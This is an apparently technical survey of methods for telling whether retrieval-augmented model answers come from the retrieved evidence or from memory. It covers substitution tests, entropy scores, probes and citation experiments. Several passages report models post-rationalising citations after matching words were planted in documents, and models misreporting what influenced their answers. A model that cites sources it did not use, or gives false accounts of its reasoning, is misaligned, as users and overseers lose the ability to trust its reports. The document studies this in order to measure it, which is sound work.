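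*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) trains a search agent partly by rewarding it when retrieved text lowers the semantic entropy of its answers. But entropy doesn't show which answer the model favors. If a passage moves a model from 90% on 1969 and 10% on 1974 to the reverse, the entropy stays at 0.33 nats even though the model now favors a different answer. The method therefore also ties the reward to correctness.

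Entropy can also fall when it should rise. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) examined cases where retrieved documents made an answer worse. A good measure would show more uncertainty in these cases, but average semantic entropy fell in all nine comparisons. The probability of one meaning is therefore a better measure of dependence than the entropy across all meanings.

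Sampling can also miss unlikely answers. If answers meaning 1931 have a probability of 0.02 without the passage, 20 samples will contain none of them about two times in three, and the estimated PMI will then be infinite. The experimenter can instead take the wordings sampled with the passage and compute their probabilities without it. This gives a finite score but leaves out any wording that was never sampled.

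### Errors in the grouping

The grouping step can separate answers that mean the same or combine answers that don't. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual methods on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of ..." General-purpose encoders, which turn a text into numbers that represent its meaning, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer had the key fact changed.

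Extra detail causes many of the wrong splits. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several answers correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added different invented details. A short answer doesn't entail a longer one with extra claims, so the software put them in separate groups and calculated nearly the maximum entropy. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each response and group those.

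This error matters especially in tests of evidence, because passages supply detail that a model may add to its answer. A model might answer "1969" without a passage and "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969" with one. If the entailment test separates these answers, the passage will seem to have changed the answer completely. The opposite error, grouping answers that differ, hides real changes. If the software puts 1931 and 1947 in the same group, a model that follows an edited passage will seem to have ignored it.

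Estimates of how often grouping fails vary with the method and the answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that entailment-based grouping of short answers was 94% accurate, and most errors separated answers that belonged together. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), 8% of 200 merged pairs clearly should not have been merged. That paper also compared entailment with matching the text of short answers. On two sets of trivia questions, every method based on agreement between answers was slightly worse at detecting errors with entailment than with text matching, with AUROC 1.1 to 2.6 points lower.

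Hoche and colleagues sampled many answers from a model and trained an encoder to place two correct answers to the same question close together and a wrong answer further away. With this encoder, semantic entropy's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.610 to 0.726. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input made a related measure slightly worse in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The question helps because it determines which differences between answers matter. "July 1969" and "1969" are the same answer if the question asks for the year, but not if it asks for the month.

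### Scoring only the words that carry the claim

An experimenter can avoid grouping by scoring only the tokens that state the fact. Suppose adding the passage raises the model's probability of beginning its answer with "The first Moon landing took place in" from 0.102 to 0.808, and the probability that 1969 comes next from 0.98 to 0.99. Multiplying the two probabilities in each condition gives the table's 0.10 without the passage and 0.80 with it. The PMI of the whole sentence is 2.08 nats, but the contrast at the year is only 0.01 nats, so nearly all of the passage's effect was on the phrasing.

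The method is harder to use when the fact is spread over several words or when a small word decides the meaning. A score that leaves out function words, as ConSens does, could miss the difference between "None of the sensors passed" and "Not all of the sensors passed."

Hoche and colleagues used their encoder to give more weight to the tokens that most affect an answer's meaning, instead of choosing tokens by hand. They applied the weights to an uncertainty measure that averages over the tokens of a single answer. The measure's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.640 to 0.678, but on HotpotQA it fell from 0.738 to 0.699. Hoche and colleagues did not test whether the weights help measure how much an answer depends on the evidence.

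### Rewording the evidence

The wording of the evidence can also affect a score. A substitution test changes both the words and the meaning of a passage, so the model may be reacting partly to the new words. A paraphrase can serve as a control because it changes only the words, so the answer should stay the same. The answer should change only when the meaning does.

The control matters most when the effect of an edit is small. In case C, where the model ignores the text, changing 1969 to 1974 lowered the probability of 1969 from 0.98 to 0.85, a difference of 0.14 nats. If a paraphrase that still gives 1969 lowers it to 0.88, a difference of 0.11 nats, there is little sign that the model responded to the new date. In case B, where the model follows the text, the edit made a difference of 2.98 nats, which rewording could hardly explain.

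In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of edit on AI agents that search and read documents, check claims and give answers with sources. All the agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but were trained with different methods. CM-RL rewarded the final result. C3 and the new method, PCCC-RL, also estimated how much individual decisions contributed by returning to a decision, trying another action and comparing the outcomes.

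There were six kinds of edit, with 300 pairs of original and edited texts for each. Meng and colleagues trained every agent eight times from different random starting points, so each percentage comes from 2,400 trials:

| Edit to the evidence | Correct response | CM-RL | C3 | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | keep the answer | 85.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Irrelevant text added | keep the answer | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
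| Necessary evidence deleted | decline, or find other support | 63.5 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Relation changed | follow the new text | 58.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Scope changed | follow the new text | 50.6 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Value changed | follow the new text | 61.0 | 66.4 | 71.0 |

PCCC-RL averaged 69.4% on the four edits that changed the meaning, compared with 92.2% on paraphrases. The agents were much better at keeping an answer than at changing it when they should.

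Some of the edits that changed the meaning altered very little text. In one text, Nila Voss "founded" an observatory. In the edited version, she "funded" it and Tomas Reed founded it. When asked who founded the observatory, the PCCC-RL agent changed its answer to Reed, while an agent with another kind of training still answered Voss. A paraphrase can change far more words without changing the right answer, so the amount of text altered is a poor guide to how much the answer should change.

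A paraphrase test is not enough by itself, because a model that answered everything from memory would pass it, even though it would fail when an edit changed the meaning of the evidence. Meng and colleagues report each kind of edit separately, so their results don't show how often an agent responded correctly to both a paraphrase and a change of meaning in the same passage.

Their success rates also mix dependence on the evidence with correct reading of it. One text stated that none of six sensors had passed calibration, and the edit changed this to "not all". The PCCC-RL agent then answered that some sensors had passed, which was wrong because the new sentence would also be true if none had passed. The agent had changed its answer in response to the text, so the answer depended on the evidence even though the evidence didn't support it. An agent could also fail a paraphrase test because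 it got the original question wrong, not because the new wording affected it. To measure dependence, an experimenter should record whether the answer changed as well as whether it was right.

### Planting words to move a citation

Wording can also determine which document a model cites. Wallat and colleagues tested this by copying a few words from a model's answer into a document that the model had not cited for them. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents with citations. The procedure was:

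1. Give the model a question from Natural Questions with five retrieved documents, and record its answer and citations.
2. Take a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of another document.
3. Put the altered document in the prompt, either in place of its original version or, if it is a random document, as an addition to the list. Then ask again and check whether the model now cites it for that phrase.

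The phrases were usually two to four tokens long and made no claim, so a model that cited documents for their content should not have cited the altered document. The model cited it in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalisation is probably common.

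These percentages cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. For random documents, the 12% is 116 citations out of 936 such cases. Those 116 citations are 8.6% of all 1,344 questions in that test.

The experiment also had no control without the planted words. A model might cite the altered document for some other reason, and the raw percentage would then be too high. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control. They ran the same documents with and without the planted words and subtracted:

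attributable rate = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | words not planted)

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Every sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to another passage. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still there.

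What the control changed depended on where the words went:

- **A retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited.** Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and the original answer did not cite this passage for the sentence. With no randomness in the model's output, the control rate has to be zero. The attributable rate therefore equals the raw rate.
- **A passage from another question.** Here the experimenters changed the passage as well as adding words, so they had to measure the control. Models cited the unrelated passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The attributable rate for Qwen was 2.1% to 10.8%.
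- **A passage that the answer had cited for another sentence.** If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the experimenters chose passages that the model already cited. The raw rate of 79% to 90% looks alarming, but the attributable rate is negative, from −10.4 to −21.1 percentage points. When only citations for the sentence in question count, the attributable rate is 10.6% to 19.7%.

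Khan and Bhuyan also stopped limiting the results to answers that repeated the planted words. Those words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model had originally written them.

Their main results come from the first kind of passage. The baseline is the ordinary Qwen model, and the other three are search agents that developers trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates in percent:

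| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The training brought no measurable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than the baseline on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The agents normally run their own searches, but here all the models received the same five passages and could not search for more. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline.

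The baseline's 14.0% on Natural Questions is far below the 57% for Command R+ on the same kind of passage. Part of the gap arises because the 57% counts only answers that repeated the phrase, but without that restriction the figure would still be around 36% to 40%. The two experiments also used different models, prompts and choices of words. For unrelated passages, their figures are close when both count every case, at 8.6% and 10.8%.

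A citation that moves shows that a few matching words were enough to change which passage the model cited, but the answer may still have depended on the evidence. The model could have read Ledger's name in the article, written its answer, and then chosen a citation by looking for similar words. Only the citation would then be unfaithful. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the answer depended on the evidence either, because the model may have attached it to an answer from memory.

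Some of the citations may also have moved for a legitimate reason. After the planting, the altered passage contains part of the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how often it applies. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, which could have made them more noticeable. Neither experiment planted a paraphrase, which would have shown whether the citation depends on the exact words or their meaning.

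To find out where the answer came from, an experimenter would have to combine planting with a substitution test, by changing the fact in the passage that the model originally cited:

| After the fact changes | After the planting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| answer changes | citation stays | The answer follows the passage, and matching words don't move the citation. |
| answer changes | citation moves | The answer follows the passage, but the model chooses its citation by matching words. |
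| answer stays | citation stays | The answer comes from memory or another passage, and the model cites a passage that supports it. |
| answer stays | citation moves | The answer comes from memory or another passage, and the model chooses its citation by matching words. |

Neither experiment included the substitution test, so we can't tell how many of the moved citations belonged to answers the model had taken from the documents.

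## Which measures best predict whether an answer will follow changed evidence?

A substitution test needs a suitable false value for every answer and a new response from the model. It would be cheaper to calculate a score for the answer the model has already written, if that score could predict the result of the test. Abbas and colleagues compared ten such scores on the same answers. They used the following procedure to find out which answers came from memory:

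1. Have the model answer a question from retrieved passages, with citations. Find a date or number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, count the answer as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, count the answer as coming from memory. Discard the case if it gives neither.

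An answer that gives both values counts as coming from the passages if it also objects to the source. Otherwise, it is discarded as unclear.

They asked 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, and supplied five passages with each. The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model:

| Model | Answers with a clear result | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% |
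| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% |

In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. But when edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967.

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. On two other datasets, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in only 4 of 89 cases and 3 of 124, too few to compare scores.

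### Ten scores compared

AUROC here shows how well a score picks out the answers from memory. The table gives the average over the six models.

| What the score measures | Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of all the passages on the disputed value | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 |
| | Change in entropy | 0.79 |
| Effect of all the passages on the whole sentence | ConSens | 0.70 |
| | Change in likelihood | 0.67 |
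| Effect of particular passages | Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| | Leave-one-out, sum | 0.62 |
| | Leave-one-out, largest | 0.61 |
| | Necessity | 0.59 |
| Support or preference | Entailment | 0.51 |
| | TrustMargin | 0.46 |

The two best scores look only at the position in the answer where the disputed value appears. They compare the model's predictions for that position with and without the passages. The change in entropy shows how much the passages reduce the model's uncertainty about what comes next. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the two sets of predictions, P and Q, differ:

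JSD(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, and it can't exceed log 2. If the passages barely change the predictions, both scores rate the answer as more likely to have come from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which deletes random parts of the evidence, on Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUROC was 0.507 with 64 deletions per answer, no better than guessing. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 on the same answers.

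Dilution partly explains this order of scores, because only one of the dozen or so tokens in a typical sentence carried the disputed value. Scoring only the value gave a higher AUROC than using the sentence's likelihood on all six models, but the gain was statistically significant on only three.

Abbas and colleagues suggest two reasons why scores based on deleting a passage do badly. Deletion removes support for every possible value instead of making the model choose between two, and the model may still find the original value in another passage or in memory. The first reason can't be right as it stands, because the best scores also rely on deletion, removing all the passages at once. The second is more convincing, since a model with no passages left can answer only from memory.

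### Knowing an answer and using the evidence

So the best scores may only measure how well the model remembers the answer. The next table supports this. It gives the average AUROC for two quantities at the disputed value, leaving out the smallest Qwen model because only six of its answers came from memory.

| Quantity | Without the passages | With the passages | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
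| Log-probability of the value | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Entropy | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The comparison predicts almost no better than the model's confidence when it is given only the question. Confidence measured with the passages present is useless for this prediction. Abbas and colleagues explain that a passage containing the answer makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the answer. With the passage present, the answer's probability is 0.95 in case A (the library date) and 0.98 in case C (the ignored passage about the Moon landing), although only the answer in case A depends on the passage.

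They then divided the Qwen2.5-7B answers according to whether the model could give the original value without any passages:

| Without the passages | Answers | Followed the edited passages | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave the value | 220 | 191 | 29 (13.2%) |
| The model didn't give the value | 205 | 199 | 6 (2.9%) |

The model was over four times as likely to answer from memory when it knew the value. But it still followed the edited passage in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the value, just as the model in case B follows the passage about the Moon landing. A score that measures knowledge can't separate these 191 answers from the other 29. Among the cases where the model knew the value, the AUROC of the change in entropy fell from 0.776 to 0.651. It was 0.812 among the cases where the model didn't know the value, but only six of those answers came from memory.

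A much cruder method does nearly as well as some of the scores. We can ask the model the question without passages and predict "from memory" whenever it gives the right value. This rule correctly classifies 29 of the 35 answers from memory and 199 of the 390 others. Its AUROC is the average of those two rates, 0.67, compared with 0.62 for ConSens and 0.54 for leave-one-out on the same model.

### Why entailment checking failed

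Abbas and colleagues tested four models as judges of entailment. The average AUROC across all pairs of judge and answering model was 0.53. Checking only the passage the answer cited didn't help.

They argue that this failure is unavoidable because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument works for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result. Abbas and colleagues had already edited the passages the judge was reading, so no passage agreed with the remembered value.

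When Qwen2.5-7B answered from the passages, the passage it cited contained the value in the answer in 96.5% of cases, compared with 0 of 35 cases when it answered from memory. A program that searched the cited passage for the value would have had an AUROC of about 0.98 for telling the two apart. The entailment model gave answers from memory a higher average score (0.329) than answers from the passages (0.214), and it had missed plain contradictions between dates.

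A better judge would have distinguished the two kinds of answer here, but only because someone had edited the passages. With the original passages, no judge could have done so by checking whether the passages supported the answer.

### When is a warning worth giving?

A system could use the best score to warn users that an answer may have come from memory. Whether the warnings help depends on their *precision*, the proportion that are correct.

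Suppose a system gives 1,000 cited answers and 82 come from memory, which is close to the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. A detector catches half of these and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, which is roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.78. It gives 41 correct warnings and 138 false ones, so its precision is only 0.23. Using the detector raises the number of answers that mislead users about their source from 82 to 179, because 41 answers from memory still have no warning and 138 other answers have a false one.

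The detector would be much more useful if answers from memory were common. If they made up half of the 1,000, the same detector would give 250 correct warnings and 75 false ones, a precision of 0.77.

The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. A false warning sends someone to check a sound citation, while a missed answer from memory leaves them trusting a misleading one. Let c be the harm of a missed answer from memory divided by the harm of a false warning. A correct warning then saves c and a false one costs 1, so the average gain per warning is:

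precision × c − (1 − precision) = precision × (1 + c) − 1

Warnings are worth giving only if their precision is above 1/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a missed warning divided by the harm of a false one. When the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues measured was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, so at that threshold warnings did more harm than good on every model they tested.

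If a missed answer is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.25. At that threshold, warnings reduced total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less for the other models. The largest reduction was 46%, also for Qwen2.5-14B, when a missed answer was five times as harmful and the system flagged 35% of its answers.

In practice, a detector would also have to find the suspicious value by itself. When Abbas and colleagues scored every date and number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

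### How reliable are the labels?

In the first version of their test, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not the titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would appear to have answered from memory. Human checkers disagreed with 18 of the 97 automatic labels they reviewed, and the unedited titles caused 15 of these disagreements.

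Editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the value cut the rate from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Other substitution tests could have the same problem if the original answer remains in a title, caption or link.

The size of the edit matters too. Most of the edited values were years, and Abbas and colleagues varied how far they moved them:

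| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B: from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model needs only a rough idea of when something happened to reject a date that is off by 150 years. Results on the larger edits therefore reflect the model's judgement as well as the source of its answer. Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included worked examples, 12.6% of the time with four compared with 5.4% with none. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

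Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, flagged the edited evidence as possibly wrong in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, while Qwen2.5-7B did so once and Llama five times. For example, when the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that date but added that it seemed too late and could be an error. It flagged 43 edits that moved the year by only two to five years.

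These responses count as following the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people independently labelled 120 of the model's responses, and their majority label matched the automatic one 83% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. A two-value label doesn't suit these answers because the model used both the passage and its memory.

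The test also covers only dates and numbers, and a model might treat an unexpected name or cause differently from an unexpected year. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a suitable date or number, compared with only 16.5% and 21.8% of the answers in the other two datasets. Between 19% and 24% of the cases had no clear result, and these may differ from the rest.

None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters, because calculating the scores requires token probabilities that the developers of the leading closed models don't provide. The rates for small models are a poor guide to larger ones, especially since frequent objections appeared only in the largest model tested.

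### Do substitution labels favour some scores?

A substitution test labels an answer as coming from memory if the model keeps it after the passage is edited. A model is more likely to keep its answer when its confidence in the original fact is high, so the test favors any score that measures that confidence beforehand. If the original answer came from the passage, the label is wrong, but the test still counts a score based on the model's knowledge as correct when it predicts that label.

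Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) similarly argue in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that tests based on contradictions confuse where an answer came from with how the model settles a disagreement.

A score that compared the original passages with edited ones would have an even greater advantage, because it would repeat the procedure that produced the labels. Abbas and colleagues tried shifting the passages' support towards another value without reusing the same edit. This gave an AUROC of 0.656, slightly below the two control versions, which scored 0.663 and 0.672.

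Labels based on removing the passages favour measures of prior knowledge even more strongly. If an answer counts as dependent only when the model can't give it without the passages, the evidence-free probability predicts the label almost by definition. For Qwen2.5-7B, removal labels would differ from the substitution labels on 197 of the 425 answers, or 46%. The model gave 191 of these without the passages but changed them to match the edited passages. It didn't give the other six without the passages, but kept them when the passages were edited. The score that best predicts one set of labels may therefore predict the other poorly.

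*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses removal labels to test whether models can report what influenced them. In the main test, a user suggests an answer along with the question. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives that answer, but does so in at most one of four attempts without the suggestion. It counts as not influential if the model gives the answer in at least three of those four attempts.

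Eleven frontier models were asked to end each response by naming any information they had relied on. They scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on influential suggestions and their accuracy on the others. Guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited the user for 55% of the influential suggestions, but also for 23% of the others. Nine of the eleven credited the user for at most 31% of the influential suggestions.

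Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own responses, after correcting the final statement to match the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. A simple rule that attributes the answer to the user whenever it matches the user's suggestion already scores 0.76 to 0.89. Unlike that rule, the trained models could distinguish, better than chance, matching answers that the suggestion changed from those the model would have given anyway.

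That is useful for knowing whether the model would have agreed with the passage without seeing it, but it doesn't measure whether the model used the passage. In case B, the model would have answered 1969 without the passage, so the correct report under these labels is that it relied on nothing, even though it would have changed its answer if the passage had given a different date.

A second comparison of scores has a similar limitation. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on one of two collections of texts about computer security. For each of 1,987 questions, they combined three passages from each collection into one document. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on these documents and concluded that the methods could not identify which passages came from the training texts. A low score could mean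 that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

The labels in this comparison record what the model had studied, which may differ from what it used, because a model may read a fact in the prompt even if it saw the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues also expect a good method to rank the passages in the same order before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 for Llama 3 8B. This requirement is reasonable for a measure of support, because training doesn't change what a passage supports. But a model that has learned a fact may really depend less on the passage, so a measure of dependence shouldn't have to meet it.

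### Looking inside the model

When the same answer can come from memory or from a passage, the model's internal activity might show which source it used. Several methods read that activity, but most have been tested on a different question.

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deletes one sentence at a time and adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergence over every token of the answer. It then applies the same measure to individual parts of the model to find those that respond most to the most important sentence. When tested on finding the sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer, the method was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier methods.

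When every sentence has a very low score, Li and colleagues recommend reporting that the model used no evidence, which they take to mean that the answer came from memory or the passages were irrelevant. But scores can also be low because several sentences contain the same fact, even though the model may have depended heavily on them.

*Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* (ICML 2026) traces how much each token in the evidence contributes to the answer through all the model's layers. Its method rates an answer as more reliable if the contributions come from relevant tokens and are concentrated in a few of them. The method's average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct was 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the next best method. This doesn't establish how well it predicts whether an answer will follow changed evidence, since a model can be correct from memory or wrong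 because it followed a false passage.

Van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

The model's decision to cite relied heavily on matching names. If the question was about Uganda, the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question differed depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying that representation from one case to the other could restore or remove the citation. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that the model may decide whether to cite separately from working out its answer. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer,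 so their results can't show whether the model used the document to answer.

Brink and colleagues came closer to measuring use. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, on examples where only one source was available:

- For a name the model could recall, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to use memory.
- For a name the model couldn't recall, they left it in the passage, so the model had to read it.

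On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes identified the source with an F1 score (averaged over the two classes) of up to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording account for part of the probes' performance. The probes still scored 0.77 to 0.81 when the passage contradicted the model's memory, a case that never occurred in training.

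In these training examples, the model always knew the answers labelled as memory and never knew the ones labelled as context. A probe could therefore have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer instead of which source it used. To check this, Brink and colleagues tested questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage, so it wasn't simply detecting that the model knew the fact.

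The main probe might instead have detected that a relevant passage contained the answer. Brink and colleagues partly tested this by putting the right answer in an unrelated passage. The main probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. But an unrelated passage is easier to rule out than a relevant one that the model has ignored. A stronger test would be to edit the relevant passages and see whether the answers the probe attributed to them change more often than the others.

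Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, changed models' internal state directly. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a *key–value cache*, which it uses when processing later tokens. Four models read a one-sentence document, answered a question, then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. When the document gave the capital of France as Paris, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as the source. When the document was irrelevant, they gave the same answer but named their own knowledge.

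Deleting the document's part of the cache after the model answered never changed this report. But when Afendulev and colleagues replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document, the report always changed to match that run, even though the wording of the question and answer was identical. The report therefore depended on information the model stored while answering, not on rereading the document.

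That information may reflect only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't distinguish between a document being available and the model using it. They also kept only runs in which the models gave the expected report, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right.

Their last experiment tested whether the stored information affects which source a model uses. They calculated the average difference between the stored numbers when the document was supporting and when it was irrelevant. They then added or subtracted this difference while two of the models answered questions with a document that contradicted their memory. Shifting the numbers towards memory changed 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's from the document's value to the remembered one. Shifting them towards the document changed 85% and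 73% in the opposite direction. Random changes of the same size usually had little effect, although they switched 24% of one model's answers towards the document.

The same internal difference therefore affects both which source a model uses and which source it later reports. But the experiment could detect a change of source only because the document and the model's memory gave different answers. When both give "Paris", pushing the model towards memory doesn't change the answer, so the experiment can't show which source the model had been using.
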